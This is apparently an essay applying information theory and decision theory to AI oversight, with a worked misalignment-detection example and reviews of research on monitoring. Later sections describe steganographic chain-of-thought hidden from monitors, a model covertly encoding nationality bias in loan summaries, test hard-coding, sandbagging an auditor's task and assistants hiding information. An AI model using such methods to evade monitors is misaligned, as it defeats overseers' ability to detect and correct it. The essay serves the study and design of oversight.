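Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the task, not the explanation method, sets the limit on how much an explanation can improve decisions. Researchers can calculate this limit before they recruit anyone. If an ideal reasoner with all the information would barely beat one who knows only the prior, the task can't show that any explanation works, and the researchers should choose another task. Hullman also complains that studies often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by a different one. A participant who was careful to avoid false alarms may then look incompetent to a researcher who is counting missed cases.

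The result about garbling applies directly when the unknown is a fact about the case, such as whether a patient is ill, but it needs more care when the unknown is the model itself. An explanation that draws on the model's internal activity isn't a function of inputs and outputs alone, so it could be valuable even to an ideal reasoner who had seen every test result. It would be redundant only for a reasoner who also had the model's weights and unlimited time to study them. Real overseers usually lack the time, and outside auditors often lack the weights too.

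### Rewarding understanding in general

Rewarding a system for improving people's understanding in general gives it no incentive to favour the facts that matter. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, ran into this problem while trying to design such a reward. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, he proposed rewarding an AI when a person it has taught answers a question correctly. If the list of possible questions were short, the AI could have the person memorise the answers. Armstrong therefore wanted the question drawn at random from a list too long for even a machine to memorise, so that the person would need a general way of working out answers.

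Many of the questions would be incomprehensible to a human, so a second AI would act as examiner and translate them. It would know only what was known before the first AI received its new evidence, and it would never talk to the person beforehand, so it couldn't leak the answers. Given that earlier knowledge, "yes" and "no" would be about equally likely for each question. The list would also include the negation of every question, so that always answering "no" wouldn't help. To save time, the exam would take place only occasionally and without warning.

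A commenter objected that most of what the new evidence changed might not matter to people, so someone could do well in the exam and still not know about the differences that mattered most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. In the invented example, ten yes-or-no questions would identify the model's writing style, and all ten could be in the exam because each is exactly 50–50. The probability that the model is misaligned starts at 1%, so the rule for selecting questions would leave out the question about misalignment.

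A few months later, Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, described this weakness in his own design. It rewarded understanding of many variables that mostly don't matter to people, such as air pressure in Antarctica, when people care about things like whether there are still free humans. He suggested instead that a person understands the important facts about a world if no short, accurate statement would radically change their view of how good that world is. An AI would fail this test if it left out that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs. But a true statement can also mislead, since the brain slugs might be a popular kind of hat that stores backup memories. Armstrong therefore amended the test to allow alarming statements whose effect would be undone by further accurate statements.

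Armstrong's test is close to the value of information, but it depends on whether a person's assessment changes, whereas Howard's depends on whether their action changes. An overseer might learn something that completely changes their opinion of a model and still have no better option than the one they had already chosen. The fact they had been missing would be important by Armstrong's test but have no value by Howard's, at least for that decision.

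### Unknown stakes and uncertain probabilities

The obvious weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the loss of 50. A single overseer who is unsure of the loss, and thinks it equally likely to be 10 or 90, can use the average, provided the report gives no information about the size of the loss. Disagreement between people is harder to handle, because a company and its critics can't calculate whose utilities to use. But anyone who deploys at a 1% risk has taken a position on the loss, even if they refuse to name one, because in the example deploying makes sense only if the loss is below 99.

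Researchers can also evaluate a report for a whole class of utilities at once. Guo and colleagues turn each decision problem into a scoring rule for beliefs. A person states a probability and receives what they would have earned by taking the best action for that probability. When the state has only two possible values, any such rule is a weighted combination of rules that each have a single threshold, between 0 and 1, at which the best action changes. So if one report does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well in every such decision problem.

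*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses the same device to define a robust value, the lowest value that the information has at any threshold. Applying this to all thresholds is too strict to be useful because, with utilities on a common scale, even a perfect report has almost no value to an overseer whose threshold is close enough to 0 or 1. People have to agree on a narrower range first, which may be easier than agreeing on a single number and can be enough. For instance, overseers who put the loss anywhere between 20 and 90 would value the sensitive detector differently, but they would all prefer it to the specific one. Hullman accepts that some subjectivity remains, since someone still has to choose which problems to study.

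The probabilities can matter as much as the utilities. Suppose the initial chance of misalignment were 0.1% instead of 1%, with the loss still at 50. A flag from the sensitive detector would then raise the chance of misalignment to about 1.8%, just under the overseer's threshold of 2%. The overseer would deploy with or without the flag, so the detector would be worth nothing. Mutual information depends on the same probabilities, but it falls gradually as they change, whereas the value of a report can drop to zero when the report no longer moves a belief past a threshold. An overseer who isn't sure whether the starting risk is 0.1% or 1% should be wary of any single estimate of a test's value.

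EVPI is easier to calculate because it doesn't require any detector's error rates. It is useful mainly for ruling out tests. In the example, the overseer can reject any test that costs more than 0.50 without knowing how well it works. A high EVPI shows only that good information would be valuable. The style report and the sensitive detector have the same ceiling of 0.50, even though one of them provides no value.

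### When another agent controls the view

The rule that information can't hurt assumes that the overseer is free to ignore it and that nothing else changes when the overseer becomes better informed. The second assumption is reasonable for Howard's contract costs, but an AI system can respond to what people see and can also decide what they see.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied the most favourable case, in which a human and an AI assistant want the same thing. Only the human fully knows what that is, and each of them sees only part of the situation. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. One might expect a perfectly aligned assistant never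 to do this.

Their counterexample involves someone installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The person asks for a list of available versions. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine, but the person can't. The assistant can't send messages and can only hide entries from the list. It does best by hiding every incompatible version, so that whatever the person picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies requires interference like this.

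The contradiction with Howard's rule disappears if we look at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. A shortened list is less informative than the full one to someone who doesn't know why entries are missing, but if they know that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, the list also shows them which versions are compatible. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level, and that hiding entries is unnecessary if the assistant can send unlimited messages or has no private information. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the paper still predicts that interference will matter.

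An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, a person is choosing between two computers that both have good general-purpose processors, and the assistant makes one of them look as if it specialises in graphics chips. The person's choice reveals a preference that the assistant can use for later jobs. The assistant loses this incentive if the person can tell it what they prefer.

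Human error is another reason to hide information. For example, someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. An ideal reasoner would choose correctly with either document and earn 4 on average. The person in the model picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected utility, so they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, they compare 4 with 0, choose correctly 98% of the time and earn about 3.93 on average. With the manual, half the time they compare 1 with 0 and choose correctly only 73% of the time. The other half, they compare 7 with 0 and almost always choose correctly, which brings their overall average to about 3.86. The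 manual contains one more bit than the summary, but the person does slightly worse with it. This result depends on the model of human error, which the researchers did not test on people.

In their simulation of how much an assistant should hide, a human chooses among five products, each with one quality that the human sees and one that the assistant may see. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding every product but one, which amounts to choosing for the human. When the human is more reliable, the assistant should hide fewer products, because hiding a product also discards what the human knew about it. When the assistant has no private information, hiding anything makes the outcome worse.

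All of these results assume an assistant that shares the human's goals. Emmons and colleagues note, citing earlier work in game theory, that introducing common knowledge can leave every player worse off when interests conflict. Their reassuring result about whole policies also requires the human to know the assistant's policy, or at least to have well-calibrated probabilities for what it might be. An overseer trying to find out whether a system is misaligned lacks that knowledge. If a list comes back with six versions instead of ten, the assistant may have removed the other four because they wouldn't work or, if it is misaligned, because it didn't want them installed.

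## The case for rate–distortion: how few bits are enough

Even an honest report has to leave things out, because its readers have limited time. Claude Shannon studied the same problem in communication by asking how few bits a sender needs if the receiver can tolerate some error. A JPEG, for example, takes up much less space than the original image because it drops detail viewers rarely notice. An overseer can likewise ask how little they need to know about an AI system to keep their mistakes tolerable.

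The answer depends on what counts as a mistake. A distortion function d(s,z) gives the loss from treating the true state s as if it were z. The rate–distortion function is the smallest mutual information that keeps the average loss at or below a chosen level D:

R(D) = min I(S;Z), over all signals Z with E[d(S,Z)] ≤ D

Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that this function is convex and never rises as D increases. So tolerating more error never takes more bits, and each further reduction in error takes at least as many bits as the last one of the same size. The function also has an inverse, which gives the smallest average loss possible with a fixed number of bits. Mutual information is still in the formula, but the aim is now for the overseer to make good enough decisions with as little of it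 as possible.

### The price of a good decision

The invented model with 1,024 writing styles shows what such a curve looks like. Distortion here is regret, the utility lost compared with the best action for the true state. As before, missing a misaligned model loses 50 units of utility and needlessly withholding an aligned one loses 1, so an overseer who deploys without any information has an average regret of 0.50. Reducing that to zero requires all 0.081 bits about misalignment. The 10 bits about style don't affect the curve, because learning them would raise the number of bits without reducing regret.

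Between these two ends, the first bits reduce regret the most. Reducing regret to 0.25 takes at least 0.0145 bits, and reducing it to 0.10 takes about 0.032. So the first 18% of the bits can remove half the regret, while the last 60% removes only the final fifth. Since the value of a report is 0.50 minus the remaining regret, the curve also shows the maximum value of any signal with a given number of bits.

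The sensitive detector leaves a regret of 0.10 and carries 0.033 bits, close to the minimum for that regret. The specific detector carries 0.035 bits but leaves a regret of 0.25. Many of its bits go towards ruling out false alarms, which hardly matter at these stakes. A cruder detector that caught 73% of misaligned models and flagged 11% of aligned ones would leave the same regret with only 0.0145 bits, less than half as many. The best possible signal with 0.035 bits would reduce regret to about 0.08.

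Now suppose that both mistakes have a loss of 1. An overseer with no information still deploys the model, and is wrong 1% of the time. A flag from the sensitive detector raises the chance of misalignment to only 15.4%, so an overseer who wants to make the fewest mistakes would deploy the model anyway. The specific detector halves the error rate, using almost exactly the minimum number of bits needed to do so.

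| | Sensitive detector | Specific detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about misalignment | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Regret if a missed misaligned model costs 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fewest bits for that regret | 0.032 | 0.0145 |
| Regret if both mistakes cost 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Fewest bits for that regret | 0 | 0.035 |

Shannon's result is about long sequences, so 0.032 bits is better understood as one model's share of a longer report than as the length of a message. Even a "yes" or "no" takes a whole symbol to send on its own. If an auditor had to report on 10,000 models like this one, a plain list of verdicts would take 10,000 bits, but a suitable code could keep the average regret at 0.10 with about 320.

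The curve also assumes that the report's writer already knows which models are misaligned and only has to decide how much to pass on. In practice nobody knows this, so real detectors make mistakes. Rate–distortion theory is therefore more useful for condensing auditors' findings than for detecting misalignment.

### Readers with limited attention

Economists have used the same mathematics to describe people who have access to more information than they can absorb. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited Shannon capacity. He showed that this limit can have much the same effect in economic models as noisy observations or adjustment costs. It could help explain why prices respond slowly to freely available news. An overseer with one afternoon to read a 200-page system card faces a similar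 limit.

*Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2005) derives people's errors from the decision they face, rather than assuming them in advance, using the example of someone choosing how much to save. Economists had often assumed that the errors were bell-shaped. Sims pointed out that such errors are the best use of limited attention when losses are quadratic, but that economists had also assumed them without that justification. Applied to oversight, his approach means that an attentive overseer with little time should be vague about writing style and careful about signs of misalignment.

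The best use of limited attention can also be coarse. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, proved for a broad class of problems that the best actions fall into a set of separate values, even when the underlying quantity and the person's goals vary smoothly. This may partly justify risk ratings such as "low" and "very low", which discard a lot of detail that a busy reader might not have used well.

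Arumugam and colleagues describe a related idea for agents that learn as they act. Learning everything about a complicated environment may take far more bits than an agent can acquire, so it can choose a simplified version to learn instead. For one such method, the total expected regret over K episodes of H steps each is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

where Γ is a constant and D is the error the agent accepts in its estimates of how good each action is. The first term is for the bits it has to learn, and the second for the errors it has decided to live with. As K grows, the second term grows faster, so an agent that will act for longer should accept less error. The same reasoning suggests that someone who will monitor a model for years should learn more about it than someone who makes a single decision, although the bound was proved for a particular learning algorithm and not for people.

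### The information bottleneck

Sometimes people know which fact they care about but have no figures for the losses. The information bottleneck is a method for this situation. It looks for a compressed description Z of some input X that still reveals as much as possible about a chosen target Y:

maximise I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The first term is the description's informativeness and the second is its complexity. Raising β increases the penalty on complexity, so the best description becomes simpler. This is a rate–distortion problem in which the distortion is the information about Y that the description loses.

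In the invented example, let X be the whole system and Y be whether it is misaligned. The bottleneck clearly improves on plain mutual information, which ranked the style report first. The report now scores −10β, because all of its bits add complexity and none are about misalignment. For the detectors, the two terms are equal, because everything they reveal about the system is about misalignment. Each detector therefore scores (1 − β) times its number of bits, so the specific detector scores higher whenever β is below 1, even if missing a misaligned model carries a loss of 50. The bottleneck gives no credit for irrelevant facts, but it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

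Lindsay Sanneman, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah ran into this limitation when they used the method to explain an AI agent's reward function, which determines how much reward the agent gets in each situation. In the 2023 version of *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, they noted that informativeness doesn't reflect that some prediction errors are worse than others. They used the bottleneck to generate explanations but judged them by distortion, which they defined as the average squared error in predicting the reward.

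### Testing the trade-off on people

The theory is useful for designing reports only if its quantities correspond to something in human readers. In a study published at the FAccT conference in 2024, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah predicted that people would understand a reward function less well as distortion rose, and would find the explanation more work as complexity rose.

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards either peaked at one square and fell with distance from it, or were random. The explanations were heat maps that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers also made maps that grouped squares by something other than their rewards, for example into vertical strips. The second experiment replaced the squares with colours whose reward changed,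 either smoothly or in steps, with the amount of blue they contained.

Participants answered two kinds of question about each explanation. For one, they ranked a set of features by importance, and the researchers compared their ranking with the correct one. For the other, called "best demonstration", they tried to give the best path through a grid, which the researchers scored by regret, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. Participants also rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 the colour one. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, 45 remained in each experiment, or about three for each of the 15 explanations of a given reward function.

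| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The figures are rank correlations, which range from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they always rise together. The link between complexity and workload was significant for only one of the four reward functions. It became significant in both experiments when the researchers pooled each experiment's two reward functions and accounted for differences between participants.

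Complexity clearly wasn't the only thing that made an explanation hard work. In the pooled analysis of the grid experiment, predicted workload started at about 80 points and rose by 34 for each unit of complexity. In the colour experiment, it started at 156 and rose by 39. The gap between the starting points is larger than the effect of two extra units of complexity in the grid experiment, although the participants and tasks also differed.

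The results for understanding were stronger, but the strongest was also the least surprising. People who had just seen a map of the rewards could say which features were more rewarding, provided the map was accurate. Choosing a good path is closer to what an overseer does, and less distorted explanations didn't reliably help people do that in the colour experiment. The researchers suggest two reasons: some people guessed the best path even with a useless explanation, and the colour map was separate from the grid where people chose their path, so they had to translate between the two. If the second reason is right, an explanation can have low distortion and still lead to poor decisions because of where it appears on the screen.

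Sanneman, Tucker and Shah propose that designers find the most complexity a user can comfortably handle and then minimise distortion at that level. This is a sensible way to write a report for a busy overseer, but the researchers knew the true reward function and used it to generate the explanations. When the worry is that a model has a hidden objective, nobody has the true objective to compress into an explanation.

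### Other uses of the idea

Several other measures of explanations borrow the language of rate and distortion, though they don't all count the same thing.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, tried to identify which parts of an image lead a classifier to its answer. They kept some of the pixels, replaced the rest with random values and measured how much the classifier's score changed. The distortion is half the average squared change, and the "rate" is the number of pixels kept. This differs from Shannon's rate–distortion function, because a pixel that is black in every image carries no bits but still adds to the rate. Macdonald and colleagues acknowledge borrowing the terminology. They also proved that finding the smallest adequate set of pixels is extremely hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method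 can even guarantee finding a set much smaller than the whole image whenever one exists. They therefore used an approximation, which did better than established methods on two image data sets, especially when it kept few pixels.

A closer match comes from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's internal activity as a small number of active features that people can try to label. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending that activity to a friend who will accept a small error. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits. If an average of L features are active out of a dictionary of N, and each active value takes B bits, the cost is at most about

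L × (B + log₂ N)

For one SAE trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 65 of 25,000 features were active at a time. At 7 bits per value, describing them takes 1,405 bits for each token, or piece of text. Sending the original activity directly would take 5,376 bits. An SAE could instead have a separate feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that only one feature was ever active. The paper says this would take 13,993 bits, but it multiplies the bits per value by log₂ of the number of features instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin, and it has an advantage in this comparison because it is allowed some error while the other two methods are exact.

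The approach seems to favour features that make sense to people. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared those with equal error, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Wider SAEs tended to memorise whole digits, and narrower ones broke them into small fragments. As in Shannon's theory, the rate is measured in bits and the error is limited. But the search covers only certain kinds of SAE, so the true minimum number of bits may be lower than the one it finds. The error is also an average over ordinary activity. A feature that became active once in a million tokens, when a model was about to do something harmful, would hardly affect that average, so the shortest description might leave it out.

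Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Rao then asks how short an explanation can be while staying within a given error of the model. The resulting curve looks like a rate–distortion function, but it describes one fixed model, whereas Shannon's function averages over everything the source might produce. Rao's main theorem is that any explanation much shorter than the model must differ from the model's output on at least one input. An overseer can tolerate this difference if the input doesn't matter.

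Another of Rao's theorems is false, and Shannon's function gives the correct bound. The theorem states that if a random function answers "yes" or "no" to each of 2ⁿ inputs, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could give the correct answers for the first 60% of the inputs and say "no" to the rest. It would be about 60% as long as the table and wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. For random answers like these, Shannon's function is 1 − h(D) bits per answer, where h(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. An error rate of 25% requires only about 0.19 bits per answer, less than a fifth of the table's length.

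Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies information theory in the opposite direction, to how well an AI system can learn what people want. Human values first have to become a judgement in someone's mind, and the person then has to express it as feedback. Each stage can carry only so many bits, and the smaller of the two limits is the capacity C of the whole channel. If there are M equally likely things the person might want, and the system is either right or wrong about which it is, then

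chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 4 bits, the system will be wrong at least half the time. Getting the error down to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't overcome this limit. That follows from the model, which assumes each label is about a new target. If a person could answer several questions about the same target, their answers could together carry more than 4 bits about it. Cao fairly describes the capacities as analogous to rate–distortion quantities. They are limits on what the channel can carry, and the formula turns them into a lower limit on the bits needed for a given error, but it doesn't find the actual minimum. Cao leaves measuring human capacity to future work, so nobody can yet put real numbers into the formula.

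### Who chooses the distortion

The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the chosen distortion. In the invented example, changing the penalty for missing a misaligned model from 50 to 1 made the sensitive detector worthless and the specific one nearly ideal. A developer who wanted to defend a particular test could look for a distortion that favoured it.

The best reply is to derive the distortion from the decision, as Sims did. If the distortion is regret, it depends only on the utilities of the overseer's actions, which are also needed to calculate the value of information. A rough range for those utilities is again enough, since the sensitive detector leaves less regret whenever missing a misaligned model is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of distortion also matters less as the report gets better, because eliminating both mistakes takes 0.081 bits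 however bad each one is.

This reply doesn't justify most of the measures researchers have used. Squared error in a reward, changes in a classifier's score and errors in reconstructing a network's activity are all easy to compute, but they don't come from any overseer's decision. By contrast, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats interpretability as the search for the least complex explanation that stays within a set distance of the model's behaviour, and lets the user choose both the distance and the situations in which it counts. An overseer could insist on accuracy in the rare situations where a model might do serious harm and accept rough approximations elsewhere.

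Even with the right distortion measure, the number of bits may be the wrong measure of how hard a description is for a human to understand. Gauderis and colleagues warn that a concise description isn't necessarily easy for a human to interpret, and that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power. The clever code for 10,000 verdicts is an extreme case, because an efficient code has no redundancy left and its 320 bits would look like a random string of zeros and ones. An overseer could read the plain list, though it is 30 times as long.

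## The case for counting only information the overseer can use

An encrypted report is even harder to read than an efficiently coded one. Suppose an auditor encrypts a page of findings with RSA, a common scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the recipient has the private key needed to decrypt it. The encrypted page carries as many bits about the findings as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one. The recipient can decrypt the page quickly, but everyone else sees what look like random characters and learns nothing they can use.

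Conditional mutual information doesn't solve this problem, because the public key already determines the answer and the reader lacks only the time to work it out. Mutual information doesn't account for that time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that does.

### A measure for limited readers

Their measure, predictive V-information, starts with a family V of predictors the observer can use. Each predictor takes in a signal and gives a probability for every possible value of the unknown fact S. The family might contain every scoring rule that fits on a card, or everything a particular language model could do with the right prompt. The penalty for each prediction is its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits.

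To calculate V-information, we first find the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without the signal:

H_V(S) = min E[−log₂ f(S)], over all f in V

We then find the lowest average loss when the predictors can see the signal Z:

H_V(S|Z) = min E[−log₂ f(S|Z)], over all f in V

The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

The family has to include predictors that ignore the signal, so the average result can't be negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the two losses are the ordinary entropies and their difference is mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the same calculation can still be negative for a single case, which means the observer would have done better to ignore the signal in that case. In the invented example, an ideal reader of the sensitive detector gains 3.9 bits from a correct flag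 and loses 0.23 bits from a false alarm.

### How computation creates usable information

Suppose an auditor gives each model the same task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. A model reacts to the label if it passes one version and fails the other. If all four combinations of results are equally common, whether a model reacts is 1 bit of information, and the two results together contain all of it.

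Now suppose the overseer uses a scorecard that awards points for each result and converts the total into a probability. Under any such scorecard, the two mismatched pairs of results together get as many points as the two matched pairs, so the scorecard can't single out the mismatches. The overseer can do no better than assign a probability of 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the results, so the usable information is zero.

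If the auditor adds a line stating whether the two results differ, the scorecard can include points for that line, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The line comes entirely from results the overseer already had, so by the data processing inequality it can't add mutual information. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption, which lets a human reader predict more from a message without adding Shannon information to it.

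Counting only information the overseer can use gives explanations credit for work that a real overseer couldn't do alone. A clear summary can then score higher than the 200 pages it summarises.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can encode a fact in such a tangled way that its internal activity has high mutual information with the fact but little usable information about it. A file of model weights is an extreme case of this for a human reader. The linear probe that predicted when the sleeper agent's trigger would fire is near the opposite extreme, because it showed that even a very simple observer could use the information.

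V-information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard, so the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from a sample become reliable as the sample grows, provided the family isn't too complex. The large differences between relevance estimates from OpenAI's embeddings and RoBERTa's would be less of a problem here, since usable information is supposed to depend on who is reading.

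Researchers have since tried to keep the limited observer without having to choose S. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026) measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from only the rules of its games and a training algorithm, although standard theory implies that it gained almost no information. Their measure doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so an overseer could get credit for learning the patterns of a model's writing style as well as its aims.

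### From log loss to any utility

Log loss is an awkward score for oversight. It requires every observer to state probabilities, and it treats all mistakes alike if they involve the same probabilities. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace it with any utility the overseer chooses. Their generalised V-information is the best expected utility that a rule d in the family can achieve with the signal, minus the best without it:

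max E[u(S, d(X,Z))] − max E[u(S, d(X))]

Here X is whatever the observer already has. The other measures follow from particular choices of observer and utility.

| Rules the observer can use | Utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | Log of the probability given to the truth | Mutual information |
| A limited family | Log of the probability given to the truth | V-information |
| Any rule | Utility of the action taken | Value of information |
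| A limited family | Utility of the action taken | Value of information to that observer |

(If X is already known, the first row gives conditional mutual information.)

In the invented example, suppose the perfect alignment report is encrypted and the sensitive detector's verdict is in plain English. The report carries more than twice as many bits about misalignment as the verdict. With the stakes used earlier, the report is worth 0.50 to an overseer who has the private key and nothing to one who doesn't, while the verdict is worth 0.40 to both.

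The measure assumes that observers choose the best rule they can follow, but people often don't. The overseer who wrongly trusted the specific detector's silence lost 0.15 in expected utility, yet the usable information in that detector would still be at least zero, because the overseer could have ignored it. Generalised V-information is therefore closer to what a well-trained overseer could gain from a report than to what a particular overseer will gain.

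### When a model can read what its monitor can't

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues developed the measure to detect steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks innocent. A model could write a chain of thought that helps it reach an answer but conceals the real reasoning from a monitor. Classical methods detect steganography by testing whether a text differs statistically from innocent text. But nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning to compare with, and a good hiding method may leave no statistical trace.

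They instead measure how much the text helps different readers. The auditor gives a task to the suspect model and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any hidden code. Each attempts the task with and without the suspect's reasoning, and the auditor measures how much the reasoning improves its score. The steganographic gap is the suspect's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing this by the suspect's improvement gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the benefit that the sentinel can't get. For example, if the reasoning raises the suspect's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 0.8.

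Since today's models are not very good at steganography, the researchers mostly tested the measure on hidden content they had created themselves:

- When they scrambled a growing share of the words before showing the reasoning to an equally capable sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.
- They trained a model to track coin flips in private code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of the words, 0.29 for one that knew some, and about zero for an identical copy of the model.
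- Giving sentinels more time to think reduced the gap, and they worked out the code words more often.

The gap depended heavily on the task. In one test, the scrambling changed the words but not the numbers. The gap was close to zero on maths problems, because the sentinel could still use the numbers to get the right answers. The same scrambling produced a large gap when the sentinel had to detect whether the reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

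The choice of sentinel mattered just as much. A weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from lightly scrambled reasoning than the model that wrote it, because the sentinel was worse at the task to begin with, and this made the gap negative. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The best sentinel for a model may therefore be a closely related model rather than the most capable one available.

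A gap of zero doesn't mean that a model is behaving well. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning the nationality. A sentinel and the model each predicted the loan decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. But neither could tell the applicant's nationality from the summary, so an overseer who understood the summaries as well as the model did would still have missed the discrimination.

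The gap did better with six kinds of hidden signal that the researchers planted in similar summaries. It was positive for all six, at 27 to 52 points. They compared it with paraphrasing, which Anthropic has used to test for hidden reasoning. If rewording a model's reasoning makes it less useful for training another model, the original wording may have concealed something. A light paraphrase completely removed only one of the six signals, and a heavier one damaged the ordinary content of 16% of the summaries. But one of the largest gaps was partly a false reading, because the sentinel had trouble with the unfamiliar style of those summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote them in its own style.

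The researchers also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message would affect none of them and so leave no gap. Adding tasks makes such messages harder to find but can't rule them out. A model might also deliberately do badly on the auditor's task to hide how much its reasoning had helped.

### Misreading and misjudging

A monitor can fail even when the model hides nothing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and predicts whether its output will have some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. The monitor in effect has to predict what the model will produce and judge whether that output has the property. If a coding model writes "I'll return the expected values", one monitor may not realise that the model is about to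 hard-code the answers to the tests, while another may realise this but see nothing wrong with it.

The paper compares a real monitor with an ideal one that reads the same reasoning, and proves that

monitor's error ≤ E[KL(π‖q)] + E[KL(g‖v)]

KL(p‖q) is the extra log loss from using the probabilities q when the true ones are p. The first term, the information gap, compares the true probabilities of the model's possible outputs, π, with the monitor's estimates, q. The second, the elicitation error, compares the correct judgement of an output, g, with the monitor's judgement, v. The sum is only an upper limit because the two errors can cancel out. It is also a loose guide to accuracy, since a total error of 0.02 nats is compatible with a loss of accuracy of up to 20 percentage points.

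The distinction is useful because the two mistakes have different remedies. A monitor that misreads a model needs more examples of how that model's reasoning leads to its outputs, while one that misjudges those outputs may need clearer instructions, more ability or more time. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect misjudging to cause most failures for now, because current models have little ability to hide their reasoning. They cite monitors that accepted misleading excuses or followed instructions planted in the text.

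If models become better at hiding their reasoning, misreading could become the main problem. In one of the paper's training runs, the estimated mutual information between reasoning and answers was the highest of any run, but the monitor could not follow the reasoning. Using the monitored model's own predictions of its outputs would remove the information gap by definition. This fits an earlier finding that a model trained to obscure its reasoning was its own best monitor. But the proof assumes access to the model's real predictions, and a misaligned model asked to monitor itself might not report them honestly.

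Usable information also helps explain why monitors sometimes do better with a model's reasoning than with its output. If the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal monitor that sees both can't do worse than one that sees the prompt and the reasoning. But for a real monitor, a plan to cheat written in plain English may be much easier to notice than the cheating itself in several hundred lines of code.

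### Whose limits?

An obvious objection is that the amount of usable information depends on the chosen family of observers. It equals mutual information if the family is powerful enough and falls to zero if the family is weak enough. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues give an example in which a signal is a noisy reading of a fact, with nothing hidden in it. A sensible reader is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap is due entirely to the sentinel's incompetence. They recommend trying several sentinels of different ability, or using human auditors as a fixed standard.

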